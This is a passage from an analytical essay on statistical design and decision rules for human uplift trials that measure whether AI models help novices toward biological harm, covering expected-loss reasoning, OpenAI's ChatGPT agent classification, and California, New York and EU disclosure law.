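current ones. With p at 6.6%, 100 earlier controls are worth about 41 current ones if the rate typically drifts by 3 points, and about 20 if it drifts by 5. However many there are, they can never be worth more than 68 or 25. A large archive of old control results is therefore much less valuable than it looks.

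FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also a draft, cites two platform trials, GBM AGILE for brain cancer and Precision Promise for pancreatic cancer, as examples of this kind of borrowing. The trials' statisticians proposed Bayesian models that try to account for changes over time. Such a model can estimate drift by using data from treatments that stay in the trial through both periods, as long as the drift affects every group alike. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because if the public gets better at using chatbots, only the AI groups will improve.

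Old control groups have an advantage here that they lack in medicine, because OpenAI and Anthropic use earlier baselines, and a control group from 2025 is closer to those baselines than one from 2027. A developer using such a baseline wants to include changes in the internet in the measurement, so only changes in recruitment or grading cause bias. If participants produce written plans, researchers could check whether grading has changed by mixing some old plans into each new batch without telling the graders.

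Neither draft binds AI companies, but both indicate what drug regulators would accept. FDA's E20 draft allows researchers to stop early, change the sample size or drop a treatment partway through, if they set out the rules in advance and control false positives. It advises more caution about steering new participants towards whichever treatment is doing best, because a trend over time can then look like a treatment effect. Its scope excludes design changes based entirely on information from outside the trial, such as the release of a new model, so it gives no direct guidance on adding new models, the feature an uplift platform needs most. The section on Bayesian methods notes that regulators have not fully agreed on it. Drug companies objected that the draft seems to require more justification for adaptive designs than for ordinary ones, Eglovitch reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest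 fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026). I think the extra justification is reasonable for AI developers, because they would be adapting trials of their own products.

### Trials twice a year, and forecasts in between

Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR who helped run the laboratory trial, proposes separating large trials from release dates. Researchers would run one about every six months, perhaps more often later, and test several models together. Companies would keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. He limits the proposal to releases that a company can largely reverse.

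If an eight-week round of laboratory work started every six months, the wait for a new model's participants to finish would average about five months, and could reach eight if the model just missed a start. Analysis would take more time. By then the company would often have released a successor, so the trial would mostly inform decisions about later models.

Righetti also suggests running a continuous trial when evidence is needed constantly, with new participants joining as new models appear. Anthropic published assessments of six models between November 2025 and September 2026, about one every two months. If 20 people joined each group every month, each model would get about 40 users and 40 concurrent controls. With 6.6% succeeding in both groups, the 95% interval for a model's gain in success rate would be about ±11 percentage points. Over a year, the average gain across all the models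 would have an interval of about ±4 points. A trial of this size could show whether AI in general was becoming more helpful, but not whether a particular model was dangerous.

He argues that adding a model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. This is true if the same people get one more chatbot to choose from, as they did in 2025. But estimating the new model's effect separately requires another group of people, with bench space and wages for each person.

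Vaccaro and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with forecasts. Researchers would fit a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

uplift = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Each β is the change in predicted uplift when a score rises by one point. A company could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run human trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set level.

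There are too few trials to fit such a formula well. Their own review of published studies lists uplift ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from trials with different tasks or grading. The model's benchmark scores were the same each time, so no formula based on benchmarks alone could predict all three ratios.

Extrapolation adds to the problem, because a company needs the forecast most when a model scores higher than any before it. For a single benchmark, the standard error of a prediction is

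s × √[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where s is the typical error of the fitted line, n is the number of models already tested, x is the new model's score, and x̄ is the average of the earlier scores xᵢ. Suppose researchers have run identical trials on five models that scored 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the line typically misses the uplift ratio by 0.3. For a model that scores 90, the standard error is 0.3 × √2.1, or about 0.43. With only five points to fit the line, the 95% range is 3.18 standard errors either way, or ±1.4. A forecast of 2.5 would then mean anything from 1.1 to 3.9, which runs from almost no uplift to well above Anthropic's acceptable level of 2.8.

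The spot checks are essential because companies that ran trials only on models with high forecasts would miss any model with a low forecast that helped people much more than its benchmark scores implied. Running human trials on a random sample of the low-forecast models would show how often this happens.

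## Turning an uncertain estimate into a safeguard decision

After a trial, a developer can apply stronger safeguards now or wait for more evidence. The trial gives an estimate and an interval, and the developer needs a rule for turning those numbers into a decision.

### Four rules

There are four obvious candidates:

- The significance rule: act if the trial finds a statistically significant benefit from AI.
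- The estimate rule: act if the estimate reaches the threshold.
- The upper-bound rule: act unless the upper end of the interval is below the threshold.
- The expected-loss rule: act if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the cost of the safeguards.

The rules give different results when applied to the 2025 laboratory trial. In their pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Two useful thresholds for comparison are a ratio of 2, which Anthropic used as a warning mark for Claude Opus 4.5, and a ratio of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect.

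The significance rule leads to waiting because the interval includes 1. The estimate rule also leads to waiting because the estimate is below both thresholds. The upper-bound rule leads to acting if the threshold is 2 and waiting if it is 5, because the upper end of the interval is 2.62.

The expected-loss rule needs the probability that the true ratio exceeds the threshold. A good approximation is to treat the uncertainty about the logarithm of the ratio as a bell curve:

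centre = (ln 0.74 + ln 2.62) / 2 ≈ 0.331

standard deviation = (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.323

The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the centre, so the probability that the ratio exceeds 2 is about 13%. The probability that it exceeds 5 is about 1 in 27,000, which is negligible even if the approximation is poor that far from the centre. As a check, the same curve gives an 85% chance that the ratio exceeds 1, almost exactly the full model's result.

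### How costs determine the required probability

Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, and let L be the loss from a miss, meaning the extra harm if the model has crossed the threshold and the developer waits. The expected loss from waiting is p × L, so the developer should act if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

This assumes that the safeguards prevent all the extra harm. If they prevent only half of it, the required probability doubles.

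If the loss from a miss is five times the loss from applying the safeguards, the developer should act when p is above 20%. If it is 20 times as large, the threshold drops to 5%. The laboratory trial's 13% falls between these thresholds.

| Rule | Threshold of 2 | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Wait | Wait |
| Estimate | Wait | Wait |
| Upper bound | Act | Wait |
| Expected loss, miss costs 5 times as much | Wait | Wait |
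| Expected loss, miss costs 20 times as much | Act | Wait |

The decision can also depend on which pooled estimate the developer uses. For the core sequence, the model's estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), which gives a 7% chance that the ratio exceeds 2. A developer who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as the burden of the safeguards would adopt them based on the estimate for a typical task, but would wait based on the estimate for the core sequence.

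The simpler rules also imply judgments about how the harm of a miss compares with the burden of safeguards. If a 95% interval is read as a statement of probability, the upper-bound rule requires safeguards whenever there is more than a 2.5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. That is right if the harm of a miss is 40 times the burden of the safeguards. The estimate rule requires them when the chance is above about 50%, which is right if the harm is only twice the burden. The significance rule is the hardest to justify, because it requires near certainty that AI helps but does not account for how much it helps.

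A sharp threshold treats ratios of 1.9 and 2.1 differently, even though the second is hardly more dangerous. A developer could instead assume that harm rises in proportion to the ratio. An average ratio of 1.42 would then mean 42% more expected harm from novices, and the developer should add safeguards if that extra harm would cost more than the safeguards. This approach needs no threshold, but the developer has to estimate how much harm novices would do without AI.

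Nobody knows L precisely, but a rough figure is better than an unstated one. Suppose a model that at least doubles novices' success raises the annual chance of a $1 trillion outbreak by 0.1 percentage points. A miss then has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. If there is a 13% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, safeguards are worth up to $130 million a year. The public would bear most of the loss, while the developer pays for the safeguards, so a company that counts only its own losses will act too late.

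### What each rule encourages developers to do

The next table shows how often each rule would trigger safeguards when the threshold is a ratio of 2. The dangerous model triples novices' success, and the harmless one raises it by a fifth. The small trial is about as precise as the laboratory trial was on its main outcome, and the large one has 16 times as many people. The expected-loss rows use only the evidence from the trial.

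| Rule | Dangerous model, small trial | Dangerous model, large trial | Harmless model, small trial | Harmless model, large trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | 45% | over 99% | 5% | 23% |
| Estimate | 75% | over 99% | 20% | under 1% |
| Upper bound | over 99% | over 99% | 87% | 7% |
| Expected loss, miss costs 5 times as much | 94% | over 99% | 50% | under 1% |
| Expected loss, miss costs 20 times as much | 99% | over 99% | 79% | 4% |

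Under the significance rule, a developer that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to run a small trial. The small trial would miss a tripling of the success rate more than half the time. Even a developer with a harmless model has a reason to keep the trial small, because a large one might detect a real but unimportant effect.

The upper-bound rule reverses this incentive. A developer with a harmless model can cut its chance of unnecessary safeguards from 87% to 7% by running a larger trial. But almost any small trial triggers safeguards, whatever the model's true effect. A ten-person pilot would usually trigger them, and so would running no trial. The rule therefore works best as a default, with safeguards applying until someone produces good evidence that the model doesn't need them.

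Under the estimate rule, a developer can improve its chance of passing by running several trials and publishing only the lowest estimate. A small trial of the dangerous model gives an estimate below 2 a quarter of the time, so a developer that ran three would have a 58% chance of passing. Registering every trial in advance would make unpublished trials harder to hide.

The expected-loss rule uses all the information in the interval, but a developer can get the answer it wants by choosing convenient values for C and L. To prevent this, the developer should publish those values before the trial, as drug researchers do with a margin.

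The rule also gives the value of a trial. If the chance of danger is 13% and missing it would cost 20 times as much as the safeguards, the developer's best choice without a trial is to apply the safeguards, at a cost of C. With a perfect trial, the developer would need them only 13% of the time, at an average cost of 0.13C. A trial is therefore worth at most 0.87C. At the laboratory trial's price of $1.9 million, even a perfect trial would pay for itself only if the safeguards cost more than about $2.2 million.

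### What a false alarm costs

Much of the downside of safeguards comes from refusing people with legitimate questions. Suppose a model has a million conversations about biology, ten of them with people planning harm. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block nine or ten people planning harm and about 10,000 students and scientists. Most of the students and scientists would lose a few minutes, but some would lose help with work on vaccines or drugs.

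Righetti of METR, in his lessons from the laboratory trial, expects such refusals to matter more as AI becomes more useful to science. He also thinks developers can reduce them by deploying safeguards early and learning from customers' complaints. If refusals are the main drawback and the filter's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the probability of danger needed to justify using it also falls about tenfold. A developer with an accurate filter can therefore justify acting on much weaker evidence. Giving vetted researchers fewer restrictions has a similar effect.

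The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on which safeguard it triggers. Blocking a narrow set of questions takes much less away from users than withholding a model, so an estimate too uncertain to justify withholding the model may well justify blocking the questions.

### The dispute over error rates

Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power at the 5% significance level and lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, while *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires p < 0.005 for new causal claims. It sets this stricter threshold because the field is young, researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data, and a false positive could set a bad precedent. It allows a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

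These standards weigh the two errors very differently. An ordinary trial, with 80% power and a 5% level, has a 20% chance of a miss and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a ratio of four to one. With the same power, the guidelines' level makes the ratio 40 to one. Vaccaro and colleagues' standard makes it one to one, which doesn't fit their view that misses are worse. A standard that did might use 99% power and a 10% level. To detect a rise in success from 5% to 15%, it would need about 276 people per group, compared with 228 under their standard.

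The guidelines warn that overestimating AI can damage trust and that underestimating it can lead to complacency and too little investment in safety. They also treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, so a result with p = 0.02 would count as "suggestive" rather than as a failure.

Much of the disagreement disappears if research claims and safeguard decisions are held to different standards of evidence. The strict level is appropriate for a researcher who writes that AI triples novices' success, because others will build on that claim. Replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals, according to the guidelines, so a surprising result from one trial deserves caution. A developer deciding whether to switch on a filter for six months can reasonably act on suggestive evidence, because it can switch the filter off again.

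The strict 0.005 level also suits a developer's claim that its model is safe, because a false positive in a non-inferiority trial means that a dangerous model passes. Using this level would raise the sample needed to rule out a 10-point gain from 106 people per group to about 184. Applying it only to evidence of danger would weaken protection, because a developer could dismiss a worrying result as merely suggestive and leave its model without safeguards.

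### Releases that a developer can reverse

The harm from a mistake depends partly on how long it lasts. If a developer hosts a model on its own computers and a later trial finds more uplift than expected, it can tighten the safeguards. METR considers a few months of elevated risk potentially tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely. The argument for tolerating the risk fails if the developer cannot withdraw the model, the stakes are too high, or the next trial is too far away.

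Suppose again that a model above the threshold causes an expected $1 billion of harm a year. If a company hosts the model and expects new evidence in six months, it risks $500 million of harm by waiting to add protection. If it instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and the model stays useful to attackers for five years, it risks $5 billion. If protection costs $100 million in both cases, it is justified when the probability that the model is above the threshold is at least 20% for the hosted model, or 2% for the published one. The laboratory trial's 13% would justify protecting the published model by a wide margin, but not the hosted one.

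But the costs are unlikely to be equal. People who download a model can remove its refusals, so the only dependable protection may be to withhold the weights, which deprives researchers and smaller companies of the model. If that loss raises the cost to $500 million, the required probability is 10%, and the developer should still withhold the weights.

A released model may also become more dangerous as people build tools around it and learn to use it well. If this eventually raised the uplift ratio by half, the chance of the ratio exceeding 2 would increase from 13% to about 55%. A trial that measures what novices can do today is therefore much weaker evidence for a permanent release than for a temporary one.

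Even when a company hosts its model, it cannot take back advice an attacker has already received, and a thief who copies the weights has them permanently. A hosted release can therefore be treated as reversible only if the weights are secure against theft.

### Combining a trial with other evidence

METR suggests that trials may be "first among equals" but should not replace other tests. One way to combine them is to start with the odds that a model has crossed the threshold, then multiply by how much more likely each result would be if it had:

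new odds = old odds × P(result if crossed) / P(result if not crossed)

Suppose that benchmarks and expert opinion suggest a 40% chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A planning trial then finds clear uplift, which has a 90% probability if the model has crossed the threshold and 45% if it has not, so the chance rises to 57%. Next, a small laboratory pilot finds no benefit, which has a 75% probability if the model has crossed the threshold and 95% if it has not, so the chance falls only to 51%. A large trial might have a 10% probability of finding no benefit if the model has crossed the threshold and 90% if it has not. If that trial had been run instead of the pilot and found no benefit, the chance would have fallen from 57% to 13%.

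An easy mistake in this calculation is to multiply results from three question sets as if they were independent when they all test the same knowledge, which produces false confidence. Evidence from an older model should also count for less.

A company should decide whether to build safeguards before it decides whether to use them. METR thinks recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Suppose a filter costs $10 million to build, and not having one when a trial finds danger would cause a release delay costing $200 million. The company should then start building once the chance of needing the filter exceeds 5%. Waiting for the trial would also give the company a strong financial reason to interpret the result favourably.

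### OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological and chemical risk, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reports that a researcher at the company later called it the first model OpenAI had classified this way for biology. OpenAI applied safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

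OpenAI argued that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that although each improvement since then looked minor by itself, such improvements could together take a model across the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, because assessing each improvement separately could miss a large total change.

The test results themselves were mixed:

- On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
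- On questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert's 42%.
- SecureBio tested it on ten very hard questions that required extensive searching of the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.
- Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience.

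SecureBio's comparison is suggestive at best. If ChatGPT agent had the same 15% chance as o3 of answering each question correctly, it would get at least four right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours a newer model.

The experts' ratings don't match the High threshold well, because it concerns novices. The experts thought that inexperienced people would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. But they also worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. Their ratings support a real possibility that the model had crossed the threshold, which is enough for the upper-bound rule but not for the estimate rule.

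OpenAI published 95% intervals for the model's benchmark scores, but warned that they could be too narrow. The intervals reflect how much the model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same questions, but not how much the score would change with different questions. A developer that applied the upper-bound rule to such an interval would sometimes find a model safe only because the interval left out part of the uncertainty.

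Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusals, automated monitoring and expert review of suspicious requests. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary, objected that OpenAI's security standard for High was too vague for outsiders to disprove OpenAI's claim to have met it. Both views can be right, because a cautious classification helps only if the resulting protections work.

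OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5 the next month, again without definitive evidence. Outsiders can't tell from either decision what probability of danger OpenAI considered high enough to justify safeguards. If it thought there was a 10% chance that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold, for example, it was implicitly treating failing to safeguard a model that had crossed it as at least ten times as bad as the burden of the safeguards. If OpenAI published even a rough probability, outsiders could see whether it applies the same standard to its next model.

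### What the law requires

No law in California or New York specifies which of these rules a developer must use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

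SB 53 does not require a human trial, a control group or a minimum sample size. A summary that reported "no significant uplift" without an uncertainty interval could comply. However, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knew its trial was too small to detect a large effect would take a legal risk by presenting the result as proof of safety.

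The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes information that people could get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot rely on this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same information. The exclusion resembles the comparison in an uplift trial whose control group has the internet but no AI.

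New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds, a phrase that SB 53 lacks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The state's financial services department will have broad power to make rules, which it might use to ask for more information about trials.

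The European Union comes closer to requiring the evidence that an expected-loss calculation needs. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with binding obligations under the AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers following the code must run state-of-the-art evaluations of each major risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable. These evaluations can include human uplift studies, benchmarks and red-teaming. Developers also commit to estimating each risk's likelihood and severity (the quantities behind p and L), according to a summary on Kris Yotam's wiki.

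### How far company thresholds bind

SB 53 gives companies' own thresholds some legal force, because breaking a published framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is about half the cost of the laboratory trial, and at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York's maximum penalty is also $1 million for a first violation but rises to $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

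A company can also change its thresholds. Under SB 53, it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*). OpenAI's leadership can also reject recommendations from the internal group that advises on safeguards, although a board committee oversees these decisions.

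OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with California's SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use and sometimes goes further, so breaking a promise that appears only there may not violate SB 53. The newer document reports that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. This describes past practice and does not commit OpenAI to using the upper-bound rule in future. OpenAI makes the final determination by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

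The document also says its system of biological tiers "quantifies" capabilities, but the tier for help to novices repeats the Preparedness Framework's wording, which contains no number. California's attorney general would therefore find it hard to prove that OpenAI had ignored this threshold, even with evidence from a large uplift trial.
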